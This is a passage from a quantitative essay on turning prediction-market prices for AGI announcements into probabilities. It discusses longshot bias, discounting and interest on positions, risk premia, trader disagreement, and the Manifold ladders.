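The other explanation is misperception, which means that people overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. Bürgi and colleagues represent it with a simple formula. If the true probability is π, the average trader believes it to be

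π + β(0.5 − π).

With β at 0.09, the average belief about an event with a 15% chance is about 18%.

The two explanations are hard to separate with simple bets, because either can make a longshot too expensive. *Explaining the Favorite–Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) uses combination bets on horse races, such as the exacta, which pays if the bettor names the first two horses in the right order.

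Suppose one horse has a 20% chance of winning, and another then has a 10% chance of coming second. An exacta, which is a bet on both results, has a 2% chance. Bettors with a taste for risk should value it like a bet on any other 2% outcome, while bettors who misjudge probabilities will misjudge each stage separately. With β at 0.09, the second group would put the stages at 22.7% and 13.6%, and so the exacta at 3.1%, but they would put a single horse with a 2% chance at 6.3%. The two explanations therefore predict different odds for combination bets, and Snowberg and Wolfers found that the actual odds fitted misperception better.

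On Kalshi, the evidence comes from a model of makers and takers. Bürgi and colleagues first asked whether disagreement among traders could explain the losses without any misperception. In that version, takers have the most extreme opinions and makers profit from them, most of all on cheap contracts, but real makers lost money on those contracts. The model matched the data only when β, the degree of misperception, was between about 0.06 and 0.12, so a fairly small misperception was enough.

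This is weaker evidence against a taste for risk than the racing bets are. The model assumes that traders care only about expected profit, which excludes a taste for risk as a reason to overpay for a longshot. Traders who enjoyed long odds could have produced similar losses.

The meaning of a corrected price depends on what causes longshot bias. If traders like risk, they may believe that a 17-cent contract has a 13% chance of paying out, and a correction recovers that belief. If they misperceive probabilities, they believe something close to 17%. A correction may then give a better forecast, but it doesn't describe what traders think.

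Longshot bias can survive because it is hard to exploit. Bürgi and colleagues note that little money is on offer at any one time. The 2.6% return to makers on expensive contracts also had a standard deviation of 33%. Spreading money over 20 uncorrelated contracts would reduce that to about 7%, but 20 contracts with a correlation of 0.3 would reduce it only to about 19%. A trader who sold longshots on many AI milestones could lose on most of them in a year like 2026.

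### Correcting a ladder

A common correction works with odds. The logit of a probability q is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln[q / (1 − q)]. If q is the market's probability and p the corrected one, then

logit(p) = a + b × logit(q).

A b above 1 moves probabilities away from 50%, which corrects longshot bias, while a b below 1 moves them towards it. A positive a raises every probability and a negative a lowers every one, which would correct a general preference for Yes. Given many settled contracts, an analyst chooses the a and b that minimise log loss, which Adamczewski recommends for fitting curves to survey forecasts. Here each contract's outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No) replaces the stated probability, and p replaces the fitted curve.

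For example, suppose a = 0 and b = 1.2. A price of 17 cents has odds of 0.205 and a logit of −1.586. Multiplying the logit by 1.2 gives −1.903, which corresponds to odds of 0.149 and a probability of 13%. The same calculation turns a price of 61 cents into a probability of 63%.

This correction is stronger than the Kalshi data support at these prices. A 17-cent contract pays out 15.8% of the time, which implies a b of only about 1.05. The same line implies a b of 1.13 at 5 cents and about 1.2 only at 3 or 4 cents. With b at 1.05, a price of 17 cents becomes a probability of 15.9%, and 61 cents becomes 61.5%.

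An analyst can correct the cumulative probability at each deadline and then subtract to get the probability of each interval. Alternatively, the analyst can subtract first, correct the interval probabilities, and rescale the results to sum to 100%, as Angelini does after removing negative values. The next table shows both methods applied to the annual figures from the April AGI ladder, after isotonic regression, with b = 1.2.

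| First announcement by any company | Uncorrected | Cumulative probabilities corrected | Intervals corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 28% | 24.4% | 28.5% |
| During 2027 | 20% | 23.2% | 18.6% |
| During 2028 | 10.5% | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| During 2029 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| During 2030 | 2.5% | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Later, or never | 39% | 36.9% | 43.2% |

The correction lowers the tail when applied to cumulative probabilities and raises it when applied to intervals. In the cumulative version, the 61% chance of an announcement before 2031 is a favourite, so the correction raises it and lowers the tail. In the interval version, every outcome is below 50%, so the correction lowers them all, to a total of 85.5%, and the smallest lose the largest share of their probability. Rescaling then adds back the missing 14.5 points in proportion to each outcome's corrected probability, and the tail gets the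 most.

With a = 0, correcting the cumulative probabilities does not move the median, because a probability of 50% stays at 50%. Correcting the intervals delays the median by about two months, if the probability for 2028 is spread evenly over the year.

For a date ladder, correcting the cumulative probabilities makes more sense than correcting the interval probabilities, because the bias comes from what people pay for contracts, and a date ladder's prices are cumulative probabilities. The interval method's results also depend on how many rungs the exchange lists. The 20% for 2027 becomes 15.9% before rescaling if it is treated as a single interval, but 13.4% if it is split into two half-years of 10% each. The cumulative method avoids this problem. It also keeps the probabilities in order, because a higher price always gives a higher corrected probability.

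In bracket markets, such as the one on Anthropic's valuation, traders buy the intervals themselves, so the correction applies to each bracket's price, and the corrected prices are then rescaled to sum to one. The correction's parameters should come from other bracket markets, since Bürgi and colleagues found a different pattern when only one contract can pay.

### Whether the correction suits AI contracts

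Applying such a correction to AI contracts assumes that their traders make the same mistakes as people who bet on elections, sports and the weather. Recent forecasts of AI progress give reason to doubt that. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that most had underestimated progress.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
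| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, as measured by the evaluator METR | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for both tests were higher than most. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress the most. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of more than 1,000 expected AI to solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formally validating the result could take several years. He had put the chance of such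 a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

If traders share this tendency, low-priced contracts on AI capabilities may be underpriced, and a correction for longshot bias would make their prices less accurate. With b at 1.2, the correction would have lowered the FrontierMath probability from 23% to 19% before the contract came true. It would also have lowered the two AGI probabilities to 13% and 15%, closer to the apparent result. The total squared error for the three contracts would still have risen, from 0.66 to 0.70, because the added error on FrontierMath would have outweighed the improvement on the other two.

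An analyst could allow for both tendencies by combining b = 1.2 with a positive a. At a price of 23 cents, an a of only 0.24 cancels the correction, and a larger one reverses it. The direction of the adjustment therefore depends on a, which nobody can yet estimate well for AI.

Past forecasts do not provide that number. Todd attributes many of his errors to a single uncertainty in early 2025, which was whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the fast and slow trends. Other forecasters who did the same would have been wrong about many measures at once, so their errors are strongly correlated. Todd had adjusted for this by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate. Traders may have adjusted too, in which case a positive value of a would correct an error they no longer make.

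Some forecasts also predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. A preliminary update in July raised the figure to about 75%. Todd adds that leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and that his own median revenue forecast for the end of 2026 may prove too high. People who buy contracts on AGI may be more like these optimists than like superforecasters.

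The AGI ladders pay out on company announcements, which are also only loosely connected to progress in capabilities. In 2026, models saturated a test sooner than traders had expected, but no company made a statement that clearly met Kalshi's rules. A positive value of a may suit contracts on test scores but be wrong for contracts on company statements.

Without a large sample of settled AI contracts, an analyst can report both the uncorrected and corrected probabilities and state the a and b used in the correction. For the later rungs of the April ladder, the correction makes little difference, raising the probability from 61% to 63%. For the July 2026 rung, it lowers the probability from 17% to 13%. But the bid and ask on that contract were 11 and 16 cents, and using the midpoint of 13.5 cents instead of the last trade would have lowered the estimate by almost as much, without any assumption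 about how traders misjudge longshots.

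## AGI contracts that pay in 2030 and 2031, and the gap between prices and beliefs

In early April 2026, Kalshi's contract on whether any company will announce AGI before 2031 had a bid of 59 cents and an ask of 64, a midpoint of about 62 cents. Reading this as a 62% chance requires assuming that traders don't mind waiting almost five years for their money, that a dollar is worth the same to them with or without AGI, and that their beliefs are not too far apart. All three assumptions are doubtful here, and dropping any one of them could change the estimate by ten percentage points or more.

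### The cost of waiting until 2031

A dollar that arrives in 4.7 years is worth less than a dollar today, because money can earn interest in the meantime. At 4% a year, its present value is

d = 1 / 1.04^4.7 = 0.83.

Suppose that all traders put the chance of an announcement at P, and that the exchange pays no interest. A Yes share is then worth Pd and a No share (1 − P)d. Together they are worth 83 cents, but the exchange issues the pair only for a full dollar, so at least one of the two buyers must overpay. Yes buyers will pay at most Pd. No buyers will pay at most (1 − P)d, so they need a Yes price of at least 1 − (1 − P)d. Between these two prices nobody wants to open a position. The width of this no-trade band is

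1 − (1 − P)d − Pd = 1 − d,

or about 17 cents, whatever the value of P. If everyone believes the chance is 62%, the band runs from 52 to 68 cents. If everyone believes it is 5%, the band runs from 4 to 21 cents, so the price could be four times the probability without giving anyone a reason to buy No.

People can still trade inside the band to close existing positions. If a Yes holder and a No holder both sell, the exchange releases the dollar backing their two shares. At any price in the band, each receives at least the present value of the share they gave up, so nothing pushes the price towards P.

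A Yes price of 62 cents therefore fits any shared belief from 54% to 75%. Dividing that price by d gives only the upper end of this range. Dividing the 38-cent No price by d gives 46%, so the two probabilities add up to about 120%.

Under these conditions, people open new positions only if they disagree. The Yes buyer's probability must exceed the No buyer's by at least 1/d − 1, or 20 percentage points, before they will jointly fund a contract that pays $1. Even traders with strong opinions can expect only low annual returns over such a long wait. A trader who believes the chance is 75% and pays 62 cents can expect about 4.1% a year. In an example from *guesstimate for prediction market returns*, a LessWrong forum post, a trader who is 95% sure of a 90-cent contract that settles in 200 days expects 10.3% a year.

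Prices of near-certain outcomes show that traders require a return for waiting. For months in 2025, No traded at about 96 cents on Polymarket's contract on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* cites this example and measures the discount on many Polymarket contracts where one side stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week and did not later collapse. The highest prices at each distance from settlement implied a required return of between 3.06% and 6.89% a year, depending on which prices counted as near-certain. Those prices probably still reflect some real doubt about the outcomes, which would make the estimated rates too high. Over 4.7 years, the estimated rates would produce a band 13 to 27 cents wide.

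Traders' discounting of delayed payouts explains only part of the errors in long-dated prices. Correcting for this reduced the calibration error (the mismatch between prices and how often events happened) by 20% for contracts more than 180 days from settlement. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, found that traders could profit from such errors only if their own discount rates were relatively low.

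### Whether waiting explains the flat end of the ladder

The wait could also explain why the April ladder was almost flat after 2028. The next table uses the 4% rate and shows the beliefs at the two edges of the band.

| Announcement before | Midpoint | Belief if Yes buyers set the price | Belief if No buyers set the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 61% | 68% | 57% |
| 2030 | 61.5% | 71% | 55% |
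| 2031 | 61.5% | 74% | 54% |

If buyers of Yes set the prices, the hazard rate is about 10% in both 2029 and 2030, whereas the midpoints give about 1% in 2029 and zero in 2030. The probabilities in the last column fall as the deadline gets later, which cumulative probabilities cannot do. At this discount, buyers of No therefore probably did not set all three prices, although the bid-ask spreads are wide enough to leave some doubt.

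These figures assume that both sides wait until the deadline. If Kalshi pays Yes holders soon after an announcement, they wait less time than No holders. Under the April ladder's distribution, an announcement before 2031 would come after about 1.1 years on average, and the band would shrink from 17 cents to 9. A 62-cent price would then be consistent with beliefs from 54% to 65%. Early payment would also remove most of this explanation for the flat end, because a Yes share with a later deadline would pay just as quickly after an early announcement.

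### Interest on open positions

Kalshi now compensates many of its traders for waiting. As of 4 December 2026, Kalshi pays 3.50% a year on cash and on open positions. If a trader could earn 4% elsewhere, waiting costs only about half a percentage point a year, and d rises to

(1.035 / 1.04)^4.7 = 0.978.

The band is then about 2 cents wide. The next table repeats the April calculation for different traders.

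| Return available elsewhere | Interest from the exchange | Width of band | Possible prices of a 5% event | Beliefs that fit 62 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | None | 17¢ | 4–21¢ | 54–75% |
| 4% | 3.5% | 2¢ | 5–7¢ | 61–63% |
| 10% | None | 36¢ | 3–39¢ | 41–97% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 25¢ | 4–29¢ | 49–83% |

The second row describes a patient American saver. Kalshi pays interest only to eligible users in the United States whose balance, including positions, averages at least $250 over the month. It calculates the interest from last traded prices, so an old trade can determine the payment on a thinly traded contract. It can also change the rate at any time, so a buyer of the 2031 contract has no guarantee of earning 3.5% until then. The rate was 4.05% when Kalshi introduced interest on positions.

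The last two rows matter because people who expect AGI soon may think they can earn much more than 4% elsewhere, for example by buying shares in AI companies. They would then offer less for Yes than their beliefs suggest, while sceptics who keep their savings in a bank would give up little by buying No. The price could therefore be too low even if both sides earn interest on their positions.

Polymarket pays a 4% holding reward only on selected markets. In March 2026, thirteen markets qualified, all about elections, national leaders or the war in Ukraine, and none about AGI. The missing interest matters little for its contract on an OpenAI announcement before 2027, since the band was only about 2 cents wide in June. It would matter far more if Polymarket listed a contract with a 2031 deadline.

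If interest narrows the band, near-certain contracts should trade closer to a dollar on Kalshi than on Polymarket. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* finds that they do for most lengths of time to settlement, although the exchanges also differ in their users, fees and rules. For traders who earn Kalshi's interest and have no better use for their money, the wait for settlement probably accounts for only a cent or two of the 2031 price.

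### Converting the price into a real-world probability

A trader may also value a dollar differently depending on whether AGI arrives. Let V₁ be the value today of a dollar paid in the outcomes with an announcement by the deadline, and V₀ the value of a dollar paid in the outcomes without one. If traders share the belief P, then the price of Yes is proportional to P × V₁ and the price of No is proportional to (1 − P) × V₀. Dividing one by the other gives

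p / (1 − p) = [P / (1 − P)] × (V₁ / V₀),

where p is the risk-neutral probability. Any discount that applies equally to both sides cancels out. The risk-neutral odds are therefore the real-world odds multiplied by the ratio R = V₁ / V₀, and solving for P gives

P = p / [p + R(1 − p)].

At 62 cents, the risk-neutral odds are 0.62 / 0.38, or 1.63. If R is 1/4, the real-world odds are 6.53 and the probability is 87%. If R is 2, the odds are 0.82 and the probability is 45%. The next table applies the same ratios to three of the April midpoints, rounded to the nearest cent.

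| Announcement before | Price | P if R = 1/4 | P if R = 1/2 | P if R = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 26¢ | 58% | 41% | 15% |
| 2028 | 46¢ | 77% | 63% | 30% |
| 2031 | 62¢ | 87% | 77% | 45% |

The median announcement date falls in the last quarter of 2026 if R is 1/4, but the probability of an announcement does not reach 50% before 2031 if R is 2. The choice of R therefore matters far more than the interpolation method or the repair for contradictory prices.

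R is below 1 if AGI makes traders richer, because an extra dollar matters less to a rich person. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) uses a relative risk aversion of two in one of its calculations. This common assumption means that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the square of a person's spending, so R is 1/4 if AGI doubles traders' spending. With a risk aversion of one, spending would have to quadruple for R to be 1/4.

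R is above 1 if AGI makes traders poorer. A programmer who expects to lose her job may buy Yes as insurance, even at a price above the contract's average payout. With a risk aversion of 2, a 29% fall in spending raises R to 2. An employee with shares in an AI company has reason to buy No, which pays if AI disappoints and the shares do badly. Those purchases push the Yes price down.

R can vary by deadline. If no company announces AGI before 2027, one may still do so in 2028, and traders who expect that will already feel richer or poorer. The value of a dollar should therefore differ less between Yes and No on an early rung than on the 2031 rung, so the 58% in the first row of the table probably reflects too large a correction.

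The contract's wording also brings R closer to 1, because an announcement made for marketing reasons would hardly change anyone's income. If half of the announcements were marketing claims, with an R of 1, and half came with real AGI, with an R of 1/4, the average R would be 0.625. The 62-cent price would then convert to a probability of 72% instead of 87%.

### Winnings that may be worthless

If AGI causes human extinction, nobody can spend the winnings from a Yes share. Andrews and Farboodi point out that money might also lose its value in an economy so productive that everyone can have whatever they want. In both cases V₁ is zero. They show that the ratio of the prices of two assets that pay at the same time depends only on beliefs about futures in which money still matters. Yes and No shares pay at the same time, so a 62-cent price leaves out the probability of these outcomes.

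The effect is small unless a large share of announcements lead to extreme outcomes. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. If 10% of announcements led to outcomes in which money is worthless, and nothing else changed its value, R would be 0.9 and the probability would rise from 62% to 64%. If half did, the probability would rise to 77%.

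Timing reduces the effect further, because Kalshi might pay Yes holders months or years before a catastrophe, leaving them time to spend the money. Those who expected a catastrophe might even value money more during that time, since they would have no reason to save it.

### What interest rates suggest about the ratio

Bond prices provide a check on R, because a safe bond pays in both cases. A bond that pays one dollar in 2031 should cost

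P × V₁ + (1 − P) × V₀.

Suppose a dollar is worth 83 cents today in the outcomes without an announcement. If P is 87% and R is 1/4, a dollar is worth 21 cents in the outcomes with an announcement. The bond should then cost about 29 cents, implying an interest rate of about 30% a year. If P is 45% and R is 2, the bond should cost about $1.21, implying a rate of −4%. US government bonds paid nothing close to either rate in 2026. Bond investors therefore seem to think an AGI announcement is much less likely than Kalshi's traders do, or to expect it to change the value of money much less.

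Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, develop this argument in full. They consider AI that raises world economic growth above 30% a year and AI that causes extinction. People who expect to be much richer later have little reason to save now, and neither do people who expect to be dead. In both cases, lenders become scarce and interest rates rise. In the simplest version, the interest rate after inflation is

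r = ρ + γg + δ,

where ρ measures impatience, g is the growth of spending, γ is risk aversion and δ is the annual chance of extinction. With γ at 1, a certain increase in growth from 2% to 30% raises the interest rate by 28 percentage points.

Their evidence comes from inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and from inflation forecasts for 89 countries. Higher growth expectations went with higher long-term interest rates. In the essay that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year interest rates were low and concluded that transformative AI was probably decades away or that markets were badly underestimating it. The question was still open in 2026. Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded in March, discusses why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not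 yet appeared in interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a debate within the Federal Reserve over the effect of AI on rates.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth may bring goods that nobody can buy today, as well as more of the same goods. If AGI leads to medicines that add decades of healthy life, a future dollar could be worth more than a present one, and people would save to buy those medicines. Chow and colleagues include models with new goods among their extensions. Even so, the value of a future dollar depends on what it will buy, and nobody knows what that will be in a world with AGI.

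Another objection is that people who expect extinction may keep saving for the futures in which it does not happen, since their choices matter only in those. The theory allows for this, because it requires only that a saved dollar be worth less on average when nobody is more likely to be alive to spend it. It is much less certain that many people actually save less for that reason. Low interest rates could also reflect a chance of explosive growth offset by a chance of long stagnation.

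People may also want wealth before AGI arrives so that they can own part of it. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) presents a model in which automation moves income from workers to those who control AI systems, and a household's share of the automated labour depends on its wealth when the technology is invented. Interest rates still rise in this model, to 10–16% for one-year loans. A Yes holder's winnings could be very valuable if the exchange pays while AI assets are still cheap, but might be worth little if it pays a year later.

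Andrews and Farboodi studied how bond yields moved around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. If good news about AI simply raised growth expectations, one would expect yields to rise.

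Under the bond formula, if a release raises P and leaves V₁ and V₀ unchanged, the bond's price rises only when V₁ is larger than V₀. One possible interpretation of falling yields is therefore that R is above 1 and the 62-cent price overstates the real-world probability. This could happen if good news for AI companies is bad news for the workers and savers who hold bonds.

The evidence is too weak to settle even the sign. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered either expected spending growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. These interpretations are very different, because the extreme outcome could be extinction. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss whether AI might lower yields by improving the government's finances and making its bonds safer, in which case the lower yields would not be evidence about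 R. Yields did not rise around releases that counted as bad news, although other Metaculus questions suggest that even those releases were mildly good news.

### Traders who disagree

We have assumed so far that all traders share one belief. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, asked what a price q reveals when traders' beliefs differ. In his model, each trader has a fixed budget that does not depend on their beliefs, cares only about expected profit, and spends the whole budget on whichever side they think is underpriced.

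If a Yes share costs q dollars, a No share costs 1 − q, and traders put a fraction s of their money into Yes, then each dollar they bring buys an average of s/q Yes shares and (1 − s)/(1 − q) No shares. The exchange issues equal numbers of each, so s must equal q. At a price of 62 cents, 62% of the money therefore belongs to people who think the chance is above 62%. This makes the price the 38th percentile of traders' beliefs, weighted by money, and the average belief could be some distance from it.

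To find the lowest possible average, suppose that 38% of the money belongs to people who are certain there will be no announcement and 62% to people who think the chance is barely above 62%. The average is then 0.62², or 38%. For the highest, suppose that 38% belongs to people who think the chance is just below 62% and 62% to people who are certain of an announcement. The average is then 2(0.62) − 0.62², or 86%. In general, the average belief lies between

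q² and 2q − q².

The bounds are widest at a price of 50 cents and narrow towards 0 and 100. A 5-cent price limits the average belief to between 0.25% and 9.75%. Traders may also learn from the price, but in Manski's model this changes nothing as long as no trader's belief moves from one side of the price to the other.

Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) calls an early draft of Manski's paper a red herring. Supporters of these markets argue that the price predicts the event well even if it doesn't equal the average belief. This argument works well for inflation contracts, which have a track record. AGI contracts have no comparable record, so the case for trusting a 62-cent price depends more on whose beliefs it combines.

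Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, give a more direct reply. Few people bet everything they have on a contract that is slightly too cheap. They assume log utility, which means that a trader values each percentage gain in wealth equally. A trader with wealth y and belief b then buys

y(b − q) / [q(1 − q)]

A negative number of Yes shares means buying No. At a price of 62 cents, a trader who has $1,000 and believes the probability is 75% buys about 552 Yes shares for $342. In Manski's model, the same trader would spend the full $1,000.

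Demand in this formula rises linearly with the gap between belief and price, so supply equals demand only when the price equals the average belief, weighted by wealth if richer traders hold different views. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that the price usually stayed close to the average when traders had other attitudes to risk. When beliefs spanned ten percentage points, the price was typically within one point of the average.

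They also tested the idea on real beliefs. Just before the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and in polls about 62% of the public thought he was more likely to win. Across several assumptions about risk and the shape of beliefs, the average probability of a Bush win that fitted both figures was between 54% and 59%. In a football forecasting contest with about 1,320 participants per game, market prices also stayed close to the participants' average forecasts.

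Traders probably disagree much more about AGI than about a football game. Suppose half the traders, with half the money, think an AGI announcement before 2031 has a 90% chance, and the other half think it has a 30% chance. Their average estimate is 60%, but the contract's price depends on how cautiously they bet.

| Attitude to risk | Price |
|---|---|
| Indifferent to risk, as in Manski's model | 50¢ |
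| Log utility | 60¢ |
| Three times as risk-averse as log utility | 64¢ |

When traders are cautious, extreme opinions affect the price most, because only traders who see a large gap between the price and their own probability bet much. Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe Manski's case as the worst case, and their evidence favours moderate risk aversion. If traders are moderately risk-averse, disagreement alone changes the estimate by a few points, far less than Manski's bounds allow.

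However, they assume that the event affects traders' wealth only through the contract itself, so nobody trades to hedge. That is reasonable for a football game but fails for AGI, because an AGI announcement could affect a trader's job, savings and life expectancy. Even with log utility, the price would then combine beliefs with each person's own value of R.

### Attempts to measure a risk premium

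A risk premium is the part of the price that comes from R differing from 1. Yang (2026), in *Are Prediction Market Prices Probabilities?*, looked for one in 290,730 settled contracts and questions from six platforms. He models the price as

p = Φ(Φ⁻¹(P) + λ),

where Φ again comes from the standard bell curve and λ measures how much the market overprices Yes. The formula comes from the pricing of catastrophe bonds.

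On Kalshi, λ was 0.187, which would turn a 62-cent price into a probability of 55%. That corresponds to an R of about 1.35. The overpricing was larger for longer-lasting contracts and close to zero for the most heavily traded ones. In a *Comment on Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) to the CFTC, Yang argues that risk aversion explains the pattern better than misperceived probabilities do, because his formula fits the data better than a standard formula for misperception.

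His results from other platforms count against this reading.

| Platform | What participants stand to gain | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Money | 0.187 |
| Polymarket | Money | 0.164 |
| Metaculus | Reputation | 0.287 |
| Good Judgment | Reputation | 0.570 |
| INFER | Reputation | 0.635 |
| Manifold | Play money | −0.218 |

Forecasters on Metaculus, Good Judgment and INFER do not buy contracts, so their forecasts should contain no risk premium, yet λ was larger there than on either exchange. A risk premium should also depend on the event. Traders should overpay for contracts that pay in a recession and underpay for those that pay in a boom, while contracts on a basketball game should carry no premium. A positive λ averaged over all subjects looks more like a general habit of overrating Yes than a risk premium. Bartlett also found this habit among Kalshi traders, along with longshot bias.

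*Do Prediction Markets Match Option Prices?* (2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing three Polymarket contracts on the price of Bitcoin with Bitcoin options. Both give risk-neutral probabilities, so a premium that all investors share should appear in both and cancel out. Polymarket's prices were still about six percentage points higher, and the gap grew with the time to expiry. The cause could be overpriced longshots, or Polymarket's traders may view risk differently from options traders. In either case, a prediction-market price may not match even the risk-neutral probability in a larger market.

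The most suggestive evidence for a real premium comes from the prices of inflation and unemployment contracts, although longshot bias could also explain those prices. Nobody has measured a premium in AI contracts.

### Whether such small stakes can carry a premium

R matters even for a $50 bet, because it depends on how AGI changes the rest of a trader's life. Losing $50 hardly changes most people's standard of living, so they should be almost indifferent to the risk of the bet itself. But if AGI doubles the wealth of a trader with log utility, they value each extra dollar in that outcome half as much.

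Traders are less likely to do this calculation when the stakes are small. Someone who bets for entertainment may just compare 62 cents with a rough idea of the probability. Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe a market of such people, in which everyone shares the same belief, trades for the excitement and tries not to overpay. The price in that market equals the shared belief, with no premium.

Hedging is also impractical at this size. Each Yes share bought at 64 cents gains only 36 cents if it pays, so a programmer who wanted to be $100,000 better off after an announcement would need about 278,000 shares, at a cost of $178,000. In early April, the contract for an announcement before 2027 offered a better hedge, because a 28-cent share gains 72 cents. The same protection would still have required nearly 139,000 shares, at a cost of about $39,000. People had traded only 5,024 contracts on the July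 2026 rung over its life.

In a large market, professional investors would limit the effect of unusual traders. If a few worried programmers pushed the price too high, a fund without those worries could sell to them. On an AGI contract, the fund would have to hold its position for years to earn a few hundred dollars. It would also have no means to hedge, which Dalen finds is true of event contracts in general. The price can therefore reflect the needs or tastes of a few people for a long time.

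Trading records could show whether any of these people are hedging. Four Pillars, a research firm, has designed a test for Kalshi's weather contracts that assumes hedgers buy before the risky period and hold until expiry, while speculators buy and sell often. On an AGI ladder, high open interest with little trading would fit hedging, but it would also fit speculators collecting 3.5% interest while they wait. The test would therefore need account records that show what else each trader owns or earns.

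## AGI dates forecast without money at stake on Manifold and Metaculus

Traders on Manifold bet a play currency called mana, and forecasters on Metaculus stake only their reputation, so neither group gives up bank interest while waiting for a question to resolve. Both sites also ask about AGI itself and cover dates far beyond Kalshi's last deadline. Their forecasts are a useful check on the cash ladders, but only if the dates are comparable. One site may publish a mean and another a median, and "AGI" can be defined by anything from a set of test scores to a vote by experts.

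### Manifold's yearly ladder

Manifold has a market for each year up to 2048 on whether AGI will arrive before that year. Each resolves to Yes if someone has created and publicly announced a system that can learn, reason and solve a wide variety of problems "much like a human being". Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* lists the prices of all 23 open markets at about 10 April 2025. Subtracting the price for an earlier year from the price for a later one gives a probability that AGI will arrive in the single year or longer period between them.

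| First arrival of AGI | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2026 | – | 5% |
| 2026 | 19 − 5 | 14% |
| 2027 | 34 − 19 | 15% |
| 2028 | 52 − 34 | 18% |
| 2029 | 65 − 52 | 13% |
| 2030–2034 | 74 − 65 | 9% |
| 2035–2039 | 80 − 74 | 6% |
| 2040–2047 | 90 − 80 | 10% |
| 2048 or later, or never | 100 − 90 | 10% |

The ladder contradicted itself only once, with 79% before 2038 and 78% before 2039. Isotonic regression would set both to 78.5%.

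The hazard rate was 27% in both 2028 and 2029, then fell to 3% in 2030. Kalshi's ladder had a similar flat stretch after 2028. The long wait for payment might explain Kalshi's, but Manifold's traders had no bank interest to lose by waiting. On Manifold, a more likely cause is that traders neglected some rungs. In a copy of the ladder from 3 April 2025, Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?* showed a 58% chance of AGI before 2030 and a 69% chance before 2033. A week later, the chance for 2030 had risen to 65%, but the chance for 2033 was still 69%.

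### Markets on the exact year

Manifold's other kind of market has one answer for each year, and only one answer wins. In the market *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*, the 2028 answer loses if AGI arrives in 2027. The creator added "specific" to the title because traders might otherwise have read the answers as cumulative and bid up the last one.

As with score brackets, adding up the probabilities of the answers from the earliest year onwards gives a ladder. For example, Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says* is a market on the first year in which most respondents to a yearly poll will say that AGI existed. In April 2025, when only five people had traded in it, its probabilities for 2024 to 2029 were 4%, 17%, 7%, 5%, 5% and 6%, which gives a total of 44% before 2030.

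A much larger market allows a better test of the ladder. Manifold's *AGI When?* resolves to the year in which an AI can pass a long, adversarial Turing test, with expert judges trying to tell it from a human. In an undated comment, a trader added the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 and got 62%. The page's headline was 2031 at the time, as it was in Manifold's copy of 8 April 2025, so the comment may date from around then. The ladder gave a 58% chance of AGI before 2030 on 3 April and 65% about a week later, so the two markets' estimates were close despite their different definitions of AGI.

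The trader asked why the headline was 2031 when a 62% chance by the end of 2029 puts the median in 2029 or earlier. Another trader replied that the headline is a weighted average of the years. The ladder's median was in late November 2028, but its mean was 2032, even with the last 10% of the probability, from 2048 onwards, counted as 2048. Counting that 10% as 2100 would raise the mean to 2037 without moving the median.

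In late 2025, The Information reported that Manifold traders gave even odds to AGI arriving before or after 2036. If that year came from a headline figure of this kind, it was a mean, and the median was probably earlier.

The agreement between the two markets did not last. Two copies of the page from 7 March 2026 show headlines of 2036 and 2038, and the copy from 9 May shows 2046. On that day, the ladder's rung for AGI before 2028 was at 15%, according to Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?*. The year market counts any date after 2048 as 2049, so a 15% chance by the end of 2027 limits its mean to

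0.15 × 2027 + 0.85 × 2049 = 2045.7.

That rounds to 2046, but the mean could be this high only if traders gave almost no chance to any year from 2028 to 2048. So the two markets must have been pricing different events, or one of the figures was wrong. Traders had pointed out that nobody seemed to be planning a suitable Turing test, and that an AI trained to be honest might fail one. Either problem would favour the 2049 answer. A large bet on that answer or a display error could also have raised the headline figure.

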